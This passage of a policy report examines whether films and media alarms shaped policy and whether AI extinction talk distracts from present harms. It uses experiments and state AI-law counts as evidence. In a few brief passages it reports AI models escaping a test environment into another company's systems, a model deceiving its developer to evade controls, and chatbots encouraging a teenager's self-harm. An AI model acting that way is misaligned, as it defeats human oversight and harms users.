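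Craig (2023), in *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War*, nevertheless credits the film with helping turn Reagan from confrontation to diplomacy. His case rests on timing. Reagan's speeches became much more conciliatory in early 1984, and soon after seeing the film he had a briefing on American plans for nuclear war that reminded him of it. Reagan made that comparison in his memoirs, but in his diary entry for that day he called the briefing "most sobering" without mentioning a resemblance. He added that the military had been preparing the plan since he asked for it in October 1981, two years before he saw the film. He had also taken part in briefings on nuclear command that November, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*.

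In the same entry, Reagan wrote that Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that someone ought to reassure them. This is a sign of the later change, but he had reasons besides the film. Craig himself lists the Soviet destruction of a Korean airliner, the bombing of the Marines in Beirut and a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow, all that autumn.

Overpeck sees no immediate effect of the film on foreign policy. The missiles went to Europe as planned, and talks took more than a year to resume. But Reagan recalled that the film convinced him nobody could win a nuclear war, and that he then sped up research into missile defence, which was not what the freeze campaigners had wanted.

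Public alarm about nuclear war in the early 1980s may have been justified. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment mistook sunlight for American missiles, and an officer had to decide that the warning was false. No nuclear war followed, but nobody knows how much of that was due to frightened people acting sensibly and how much to luck.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the film's success to living memory of bombed cities. But the audience studies found that it made the issue more salient without changing opinions about weapons policy. The explanation also fits Europe and Japan better than the Americans who watched the film, few of whom had lived through the bombing of a city. Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis notes that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared. So a vivid film about a danger people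 remembered did not reverse the trend. If memory does matter, though, messages about AI catastrophe should become more persuasive as real incidents accumulate, and the focus groups that heard about the Hugging Face break-in offer some support for this.

### *WarGames* and computer security

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games dials into the American military's air-defence computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. One of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, had served snacks at his parents' parties when the Reagans were guests, and he arranged for them to see the film. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* includes his account.

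*'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) draws on interviews and Reagan Library documents to describe how President Reagan responded to the film. Days after watching it, he interrupted a White House meeting on arms talks to describe the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Reagan's question led to studies and memos, and eventually to a directive on computer security.

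| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1977 | President Carter's directive on protecting telecommunications |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* at Camp David |
| 8 June 1983 | He asks Vessey about it |
| 29 August 1983 | Officials first meet to rewrite the 1977 directive |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs the new directive, NSDD-145 |
| July 1990 | President George H. W. Bush signs a revised version |

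A CIA copy of the draft *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) supports part of this account. According to its September 1983 cover sheet, a White House official had recently convened a working group to rewrite the 1977 policy, and adding computers significantly changed the policy's scope. The rewrite began less than three months after the president asked his question and added the subject he had asked about, as we would expect if the film had mattered.

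We would also expect this if an old policy needed updating. Neither the draft nor the published part of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) mentions the film. They cite new technology and foreign spying as the reasons for the policy. This is only weak evidence against Kaplan's account, since officials would be unlikely to cite a film in a presidential directive even if it had influenced them.

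New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* and MEL Magazine both rely on Kaplan's book for Reagan's question and its consequences, so they don't independently confirm that part of the story. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, confirms that Reagan later brought it up with members of Congress. Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's policy, but he is talking about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union. Reagan already had firm views on those subjects and had probably thought much less about computer security.

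The alarm raised by *WarGames* proved right, though more about the vulnerability of computers in general than about teenagers starting a war. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network. The film's writers consulted him, and he told them that military officers left connections open so that they could work from home at weekends. Specialists had heard his warning sixteen years before the film brought it to the president.

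The policy was less well suited to the harm. The directive made the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the national manager for securing government systems. Kaplan writes that it also put the agency in charge of business and personal computers. Under the published text, which is milder, the government was to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private companies. Even so, Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving a spy agency any such role at home, and Congress passed a law to override that part of the directive.

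Congressional committees also showed clips from the film at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, the forerunners of the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to MEL Magazine. But legislators had evidence of real hacking as well. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and a member of the group testified to Congress.

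Nobody seems to have surveyed the public before and after the film. A change in public opinion isn't needed to explain what followed, because a president saw the film and asked a general a question.

### Genetically modified food in Britain

In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that rats fed genetically modified (GM) potatoes had grown poorly and had weaker immune systems. His institute suspended him. In February 1999 a group of scientists defended him, and newspapers ran stories about "Frankenstein food" for weeks. The Daily Mirror drew Tony Blair, the prime minister, as Frankenstein's monster after he said he ate GM food. Newspapers used the Frankenstein story to present scientists as reckless inventors and shoppers as their victims.

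In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, support for GM food among British people who took a clear position fell from roughly two thirds in 1996 to just under half in 1999, then recovered to over 60% in 2002. The timing fits the newspaper coverage, but surveys three years apart can't show how much of the fall the coverage caused. Support fell by about as much in France, where the British press has few readers, and didn't recover, so there were also causes beyond the British press.

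One likely cause was mad cow disease. British ministers had insisted for years, despite warnings, that beef was safe, but in 1996 they admitted that infected cattle had probably given people a fatal brain disease. A shopper in 1999 had good reason to doubt a minister who said that a new food was safe, regardless of what newspapers printed.

The British press can't have caused all of Europe's rules on GM crops. The European Union had regulated the crops since 1990, and its governments stopped approving new ones in October 1998, four months before the "Frankenstein" headlines. Countries such as France, Greece and Denmark led the resistance, while Blair's government broadly favoured the crops. The freeze lasted until 2004, by which time new laws required labels on food with more than 0.9% GM content in any ingredient. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products within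 months of the headlines, which is probably the clearest effect of the coverage.

The alarm about eating GM food was out of proportion to the danger. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found Pusztai's experiments flawed in 1999. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to health than other foods. There was also a less dramatic worry about farmland wildlife. Large British field trials found in 2003 that two of the three GM crops tested left fewer weeds and seeds for insects and birds than conventional crops did, because farmers could spray them with stronger weedkillers. Framing GM food as monstrous drew attention to the wrong harm, and European labels on GM food don't cover effects on wildlife.

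### Violent video games in California

People worried about video games before the games had the realistic violence that California later tried to keep from children. In the 1980s, according to Smithsonian Magazine, teachers, therapists and local officials warned that arcade games would make young people aggressive, isolated and addicted, and give them "Space Invaders Wrist". The concern became much more serious in 1999, after two students who had played the shooting game *Doom* murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in Colorado. News reports listed the game among the possible causes.

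California passed a law in 2005 that banned the sale or rental of violent games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. It covered games in which a player could kill, maim or sexually assault a human figure in certain offensive ways. In a 2010 poll for Common Sense Media, a group that supported the law, 72% of American adults backed a ban on selling the most violent games to children without a parent's consent. The psychologist Andrew Przybylski found in 2014 that older people and people with little experience of games were more likely to think that games cause real aggression.

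The law never took effect. Game companies sued, lower courts blocked it, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that video games are protected speech, like books and plays, so the state needed a compelling reason and strong evidence. He found that the state's studies mostly showed correlations, and that the effects they reported were small and no different from those of cartoons. He also recounted earlier alarms about cheap novels, films, radio dramas and comic books, and his opinion is probably the most influential use of the argument from past panics. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the studies were good enough for the legislature to rely on.

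Later research has mostly favoured Scalia's reading. In a 2019 study of about a thousand British teenagers and their parents, Przybylski and Netta Weinstein, who had registered their predictions in advance, found no link between time spent on violent games and aggressive behaviour. The American Psychological Association concluded in 2015 that violent games increase milder aggression, such as hostile thoughts and minor acts, but that there was too little evidence about criminal violence. In the United States, arrests of young people for violent crime fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and 2011, while games became far more popular. Many other things changed in those years, so the fall doesn't prove that games are harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with a large effect.

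This case fits Orben's cycle better than the previous three. Children had a new pastime, a social problem frightened people, politicians offered a simple remedy, and scientists were still arguing when phones and social media became the main worry.

### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's executive order

In 2023 another president, Joe Biden, saw a film about computers at Camp David, and a policy followed. The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* is a rogue AI called the Entity, which tricks a submarine into sinking itself in the opening scenes. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

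According to Reed, the film added to an existing worry, and the dates are consistent with this. The White House had called in the heads of AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened. On 21 July, nine days after it opened, the administration announced voluntary promises from seven companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Reed also said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recording.

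Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Much of the rest dealt with present harms such as discrimination and fraud, and with labelling AI-generated content. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute continued under a new name and with a different emphasis.

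If the film had strongly influenced the order, the order might include more about AI that deceives military systems. More likely, the film helped interest a busy president in work his staff were already doing.

### The argument from past panics

In 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes restrictive technology policy, published *Policymakers, Don't Take Your Clues from "Techno-pocalypse" Movies*. The piece says that fear of evil machines goes back more than 200 years and that fixating on doomsday plots could produce policies that slow innovation. Its example is a 2013 Senate hearing on threats from space, where a senator cited *Armageddon*, a film in which a team tries to blow up an asteroid, and an expert witness had to explain that this was not how to stop one.

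Legal critics of AI regulation have since developed the argument. They say decades of films about rebellious machines have taught audiences to view AI negatively, and that proposals to pause or license AI development draw on the resulting fear. They argue that a pause would be hard to lift because people tend to stick with whatever rule is in force, and that licensing could hold back innovation. They conclude that policymakers should correct for the influence of science fiction before deciding anything.

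These cases give some support to the point about pauses. Europe's freeze on GM crops lasted almost six years, and British opinion had largely recovered before it ended. But Biden's order was revoked in a day, and Congress reduced the NSA's powers within a few years. How long a rule lasts seems to depend on how many people have to agree to lift it. One president could revoke Biden's order, whereas a group of reluctant governments had to approve each GM crop. This is an argument for choosing rules that are easy to undo or that expire unless renewed, whether or not films influenced the people involved.

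The claim that films explain the fear is weaker. In the Delaware survey, frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of AI development than other people. A belief can also be true even if a film caused it. *Armageddon* was right that an asteroid could hit the Earth, even though it was wrong about how to deflect one. The Senate hearing took place a month after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that advisers on *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* hoped to stop people laughing at the subject. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid and changed its orbit.

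Films can still mislead about which danger deserves attention. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, American defence officials use pop culture to explain military AI, and talk of Terminators may hide duller uses such as data processing and decision support. Coverage of GM food had the same fault, because the frightening story and the better-supported one were about different harms.

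ITIF's article also relied on the claim that no evidence showed AI to be anywhere near as sophisticated as it is in films. That was reasonable in 2016, but the claim would need much more support after a year in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

Lists of technology panics and accounts of Hollywood's influence both tend to choose cases by how they ended, so they can't show how often alarms are right or how often films change policy. Lists of panics include radio, comic books and arcade games because these turned out to be mostly harmless, and omit leaded petrol because it was harmful. Accounts of Hollywood's influence cite *WarGames* because a president asked a general about it and a policy followed, and they leave out the many thrillers that prompted no such question.

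Even if most past alarms about technology were false, a new alarm would not be a reason to worry less. Suppose that one new technology in five does serious harm, and that newspapers raise the alarm about 90% of the harmful ones and 60% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 technologies, 18 harmful and 48 harmless ones would get alarming coverage, so nearly three quarters of the alarms would be false. Yet a technology that got such coverage would have a 27% chance of being harmful, compared with 20% for one picked at random. An alarm would be a sign of safety only if newspapers were more likely to raise it about harmless technologies than harmful ones. A long record of false alarms does show that the coverage is weak evidence, and that people should look at the evidence about the technology itself.

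Orben's cases are also mostly about children's leisure, so they are a good guide to the alarm over chatbot companions but not to the alarm over bank fraud or losing control of AI. She argues that governments may have to act on incomplete evidence, because by the time research has caught up, a technology may be so embedded in daily life that controlling it is slow and expensive.

A fairer test would start from the alarms instead of the outcomes. Researchers could list every technology that a set of newspapers described as dangerous in, say, 1985, then record what governments did about each one and what harm experts had found forty years later. They would still have to estimate what would have happened without government action, as atmospheric scientists did for ozone. Such a list could provide very little evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a case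 in which it happened.

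## Whether attention to one AI harm takes it from others

When British newspapers ran stories about "Frankenstein food", readers worried about eating GM crops, although there was better evidence of harm to farmland wildlife. Critics of the AI industry think stories about human extinction mislead people in a similar way, by drawing attention away from deepfakes, biased decisions and lost jobs. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. The effect it describes is an example of crowding out, in which attention to one harm reduces attention to another.

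### The argument and the replies

The hypothesis has four steps:

1. Stories about extinction attract a lot of attention.
2. People and institutions have only so much attention to give.
3. Concern about present harms therefore falls.
4. Governments therefore do less about present harms.

The best-known defence is *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal Nature. The editors complained that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which encourages investment in technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that doomsday talk lets executives and technologists dominate the debate about risk while other people go unheard. Both complaints could be right even if attention were unlimited. For example, executives could dominate a public inquiry that spent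 as much time on biased hiring software as on extinction.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender come closer to the four steps in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They say that companies use poor research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example is the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary promises. In their view, these promises hinted at an apocalypse and left out real harms such as wrongful arrests and housing discrimination. Critics were still making this argument in May 2026, when Bender and others spoke to the BBC for an article that Tech Policy Lab describes in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

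The campaign group AlgorithmWatch raises a different objection in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It argues that people who set priorities by long-term risk assume superintelligent AI will arrive, which limits the policies they consider. A government that accepts this assumption may plan for such systems without asking whether companies should build them. But many people who fear human extinction from AI do ask that question. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems.

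The philosopher Huw Price, replying to Nature's editors in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He also asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both. His principle is a reason to pay attention to extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so takes no attention from other harms. Brauner and Chan go further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for Time, and argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

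Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that the long-term danger could be real but recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks, because resources are limited. Someone could agree with this recommendation without believing that extinction stories have distracted anyone from those risks so far.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the effects that critics blame on extinction talk, to try to find out whether it has taken attention from other AI harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT led to both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Uuk works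 for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer, though Newsom's decisions on the bills are public record.

Attention can be limited without extinction taking any of it from present harms, because some could come from subjects other than AI. Suppose someone spends 100 minutes a month on news about AI harms, 10 of them on extinction. After a wave of extinction stories, she spends 150 minutes, 45 of them on extinction. Extinction's share has tripled, from 10% to 30%, but she now spends 105 minutes on present harms instead of 90. If extinction's share rises from s to s′, present harms lose time only if the total grows by a factor of less than

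(1 − s) / (1 − s′)

which is 0.9 / 0.7 here, or about 1.29. In her case the total grew by a factor of 1.5.

When more people chose AI in general as a priority in Navigator Research's 2026 surveys, most of the added choices probably replaced other issues, because each person could pick only five.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that existential risk narratives about AI reduce concern about its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments from 2024.

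| Experiment | Date | Participants | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February | 3,000 Americans | Capability |
| Study 2 | 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood and impact |
| Study 3 | 13 June | 4,800 Americans | Capability, likelihood and impact |

In each study, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic, which was extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. The control group read none. Everyone then rated extinction risks, present harms and benefits separately.

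The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. After Study 1, the researchers realised that answers might mix up how probable people thought a harm was with how bad they thought it would be, so they added separate questions. These asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

The extinction headlines led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing extinction, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. On a ten-point scale, also used in Study 3, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

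The extinction headlines did not make people see AI as less capable of causing present harms. They raised ratings of that capability by 0.18 in Study 1, nearly two thirds of the rise for extinction. The rise in Study 3 was 0.12, which could be due to chance after the same allowance. Reading that AI might kill everyone may well make people think AI is dangerous in other ways too.

One result points the other way. In Study 2, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. Taken alone, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. But the researchers had registered 27 hypotheses for that study, and if all of them were false, 27 independent tests would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. After they corrected for the number of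 tests, the p-value for this result was 0.051, just above that threshold.

The fall is too close to the significance threshold to dismiss. But when Study 3 repeated the test, the same headlines raised the perceived impact of present harms by 0.11 points, which is well within chance. Judging by the p-values, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.15. Their simple average is a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2. The experiments are therefore compatible with no effect, or with a fall of about a third of a point on a ten-point scale.

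The results of the two studies also differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person in that study rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while people in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference could help explain the gap in results.

The fall in impact ratings could plausibly be real, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity may think an unfair loan decision is minor in comparison. But the same people also rated present harms as 0.36 points more likely, though this rise was not significant after correction. If a participant would otherwise have rated present harms 7 for likelihood and 7 for impact, the two changes would lower the product of her ratings from 49 to about 48.4, leaving her hardly less worried overall.

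Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of both about equally. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as much greater concern about present harms. That slightly overstates the result, because people can think a plane crash is much less likely than a delayed flight and still care more about preventing it.

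Separate ratings are also a weak test of whether attention is limited, because participants don't have to choose between harms. The researchers measured outcomes that would test this better, including a ranking of the harms, the importance of other social issues, a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, support for AI policies. The article discusses only the three ratings, and the rest are in a supplement. Its main conclusion is therefore about how people judge harms, not which ones they would put first or which policies they would support.

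### Newsrooms, summits and officials

The participants read five headlines once and answered questions immediately, so Gilardi and Hoes can't tell what years of coverage would do or how editors and legislators divide their time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes a more cautious claim than the title suggests. She says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

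*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence that attention to one AI harm does not distract individuals from others, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

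Article counts put a rough limit on how much newspaper coverage existential risks could have taken from present harms. In the study of news from 27 countries, existential risks appeared in 7.2% of the articles about AI harms. If editors had replaced all of those articles with ones about present harms, coverage of present harms would have been about 8% higher. The true loss is probably smaller, because some of those articles also covered present harms and some editors would have used the space for something other than AI. The counts don't show whether extinction stories took more than their share of front pages.

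Summits are a better case for the hypothesis because they have short agendas. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one covered harms to society such as bias and damage to elections. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. But by the Paris summit of February 2025, according to Brookings, policymakers had moved away from existential risk.

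Local officials in the United States seem to have become more willing to regulate AI when warnings about extinction were most prominent. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. The second survey took place around the time scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction risk. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

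The officials also favoured rules on present harms. Across the two surveys, 80% backed stricter data privacy rules and 52% backed checks for bias in hiring software. These figures don't show whether support for those rules rose or fell as extinction warnings spread. ChatGPT was also released between the surveys, and probably did more than the warnings to raise support for regulation.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, had argued that extinction talk was a distraction, but in 2025 he said he had been wrong. He didn't think it had reduced individuals' concern about present harms or weakened the groups that campaign on them. He said that since Biden's executive order, people worried about safety and people worried about ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

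### Do stories about jobs, children and deepfakes leave less room for alignment?

People who worry about extinction often have the opposite complaint. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post from 2026, says that policymakers are "worried about the wrong risks". It also reports that in 2023 industry met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society did. *Nature*'s editors had complained about much the same imbalance, although they wanted to hear less about extinction.

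The Zurich experiments don't settle whether reading about present harms reduces concern about extinction, even though they included a group who read only about present harms. The article charts that group's ratings of extinction, but its written results cover the effects of the extinction headlines. Those effects don't imply the same effects in reverse, because the two kinds of story may give people different ideas of what AI is.

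Stories about deepfakes usually involve a criminal using software that does what its user wants, so the obvious remedy is to punish the user. People who hear mostly such stories may come to see AI as a tool and find it hard to imagine a system doing something nobody asked for, which is the usual alignment problem. Stories about lost jobs also make AI look like a tool, because an employer decides to replace the workers.

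Stories about chatbots harming children can also teach readers about alignment. If a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to harm himself, the company presumably didn't want that, and he may not have either. A parent who reads about the case learns that developers can't fully control what their systems do, even if the story never uses the word "alignment". Whether coverage of present harms draws attention away from alignment may therefore depend on which harms journalists cover.

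Between 2025 and early 2026, the news coverage counted by CARMA shifted in emphasis from AI beyond human oversight to cybercrime and misinformation. Public worry about extinction does not seem to have fallen as a result, since YouGov found that it had grown among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. Other events, including the break-in at Hugging Face, may have sustained that worry, so this is only weak evidence against crowding out.

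The Engagious focus groups heard about present harms first, and many participants still took catastrophe seriously. But no group heard about catastrophe alone, so hearing about present harms first may have raised, lowered or not changed participants' concern about catastrophe.

No later experiment seems to have tested the question directly. To do so, researchers could randomly assign participants to read about deepfakes, about chatbots and children, or nothing at all, then ask them to divide a fixed 100 hours of a legislature's time among a list of issues. Suppose people who read nothing gave AI 20 hours, including 5 for testing whether powerful systems behave as intended. If people who read about deepfakes gave AI 30 hours but testing only 3, the story would have raised AI's priority while drawing time away from that testing. Asking participants to rate each issue separately would probably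 miss this shift.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to use public pressure over everyday AI harms to reduce catastrophic risk as well. If voters are satisfied once legislators have dealt with chatbots, that pressure could disappear before anyone passes a law on testing AI systems.

### American laws by type of harm

A legislature's time is more literally limited than a newspaper reader's, because it has a fixed number of days for hearings and votes. If AI harms compete for attention, that should show up in the laws it passes.

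Congress has passed one notable law on AI harms, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. According to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, Congress had not passed any broader AI framework.

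States have done much more. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, published by the legislative tracking service MultiState, counted 144 state AI laws in 2025, from 1,208 bills. Of these laws, 67 (46%) restricted deepfakes, 27 contained no requirements and 22 covered only government's own use of AI. The remaining 28 put requirements on private developers or users of AI. Two of those, one in California and one in New York, covered the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

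In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 state AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Researchers at New York University, where he works, count more broadly than MultiState and found 159 state AI laws for 2025.

| Subject of state laws | Enacted in 2025 | Enacted in 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 | No comparable count |
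| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
| Frontier-model safety | 2 | 0 (Illinois passed a bill that became law later) |
| Data centres (counted separately from AI laws) | 37 | 28 |

Companion chatbots are programs designed for ongoing, personal conversation. The number of laws on them depends on the definition used. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with such laws, including California and New York, which passed theirs in 2025. Three of the laws were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Common requirements include telling users they are talking to a machine, protecting children and responding to users in crisis.

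These laws multiplied after the reports of teenagers' suicides that sent people searching for "AI regulation" in August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) puts the number of state chatbot bills at nearly 100. By Brennen's figures, about one in seven chatbot bills became law. Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills of all kinds, which suggests that about one in fourteen AI bills became law. The comparison is rough because different groups did the counting, but chatbots seem to have been easier to legislate on than most AI subjects.

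Far fewer laws cover frontier models. The California and New York laws require developers of the most powerful systems to write safety plans, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. Illinois became the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law also requires outside audits, which Engine says begin in 2028. Connecticut adopted only protections for employees who report concerns.

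These laws are the most closely related to alignment. The incidents that companies must report under California's law include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Such deception is one of the problems that films and television rarely show.

Comparing 67 deepfake laws with two on frontier models exaggerates the difference in attention. Every state has its own criminal code, so banning fake nude pictures nationwide takes up to fifty state laws. Only a few companies build frontier models, and most of the leading American ones are in California, so one law there can cover much of the industry. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill after opposing similar proposals, and described the process as a few large states setting a standard that the rest of the country follows.

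### Whether one kind of law displaced another

The two states that passed the first frontier-model laws in 2025 also passed the first two companion-chatbot laws that year. By autumn 2026, two of the twelve states on Tobey and colleagues' list had a frontier law, compared with one of the other 38. If laws on children and chatbots took legislators' time away from laws on catastrophic risk, we would expect the reverse.

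With only three frontier-model laws, though, a pattern at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in seven. California and New York also have large, professional legislatures under Democratic control, which probably explains why they passed both frontier-model and companion-chatbot laws. A small state whose legislature meets for two or three months may have to choose between the two. The record is compatible with crowding out in such states, since Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska all passed companion-chatbot laws and have no frontier-model law. But they might not have passed one anyway, because so few companies build such models.

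California's history gives some support to both sides. Governor Newsom signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 and a frontier-model law a year later, so the laws on present harms didn't prevent one on catastrophic risk. But when he vetoed an earlier catastrophic-risk bill in 2024, one of his reasons was that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models, so attention to other risks became an argument against regulating the largest systems. He also said the bill could burden companies and hold back innovation, which may have mattered more.

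Legal protections against bias weakened more in 2026 than those against other present harms. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law that would have required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination by AI systems. In May 2026, before it took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law based on notice and disclosure. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of such broad protections across the states, though at least six states passed laws restricting health insurers' use of AI.

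The sequence of events in Colorado suggests causes other than distraction, even though talk of extinction had grown in the meantime. Companies and politicians had pressed for changes to the law, a federal lawsuit backed by the Department of Justice challenged it, and a court suspended its enforcement. If concern about catastrophic risk had replaced concern about bias, we would also expect more than one state to have passed a frontier AI law in 2026.

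Federal pressure may also explain which harms replaced bias. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling officials to challenge state AI laws they considered burdensome, but it left room for laws on child safety and data centres. State legislators then passed many laws on both. Brennen thinks these subjects would have attracted attention anyway and that the order made them safer choices. If so, some present harms did displace another, but lawsuits and the threat of losing federal money caused this more than news coverage did.

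Congress has had trouble agreeing on AI, which is different from lacking time to discuss it. The Take It Down Act passed the Senate without a recorded vote and the House by 409 to 2, so it took very little debating time. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members had introduced dozens of other AI bills. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, report that by mid-September there was almost no chance of passing one before the midterm elections, although a few senators were still trying.

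The main dispute was over whether a federal law should override state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that would do so for three years. A safety group objected that the proposal did too little about advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, let the government block dangerous models, and make companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care.

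Such a bargain could make harms compete in a way that the distraction hypothesis doesn't cover. Even if voters cared about deepfakes, chatbots and dangerous models at once, Congress might give up state protections against some present harms to get a federal law on catastrophic risk. How much protection voters would lose depends on which state laws the final text exempts. Trump's order suggests that child safety laws would be the most likely to survive.
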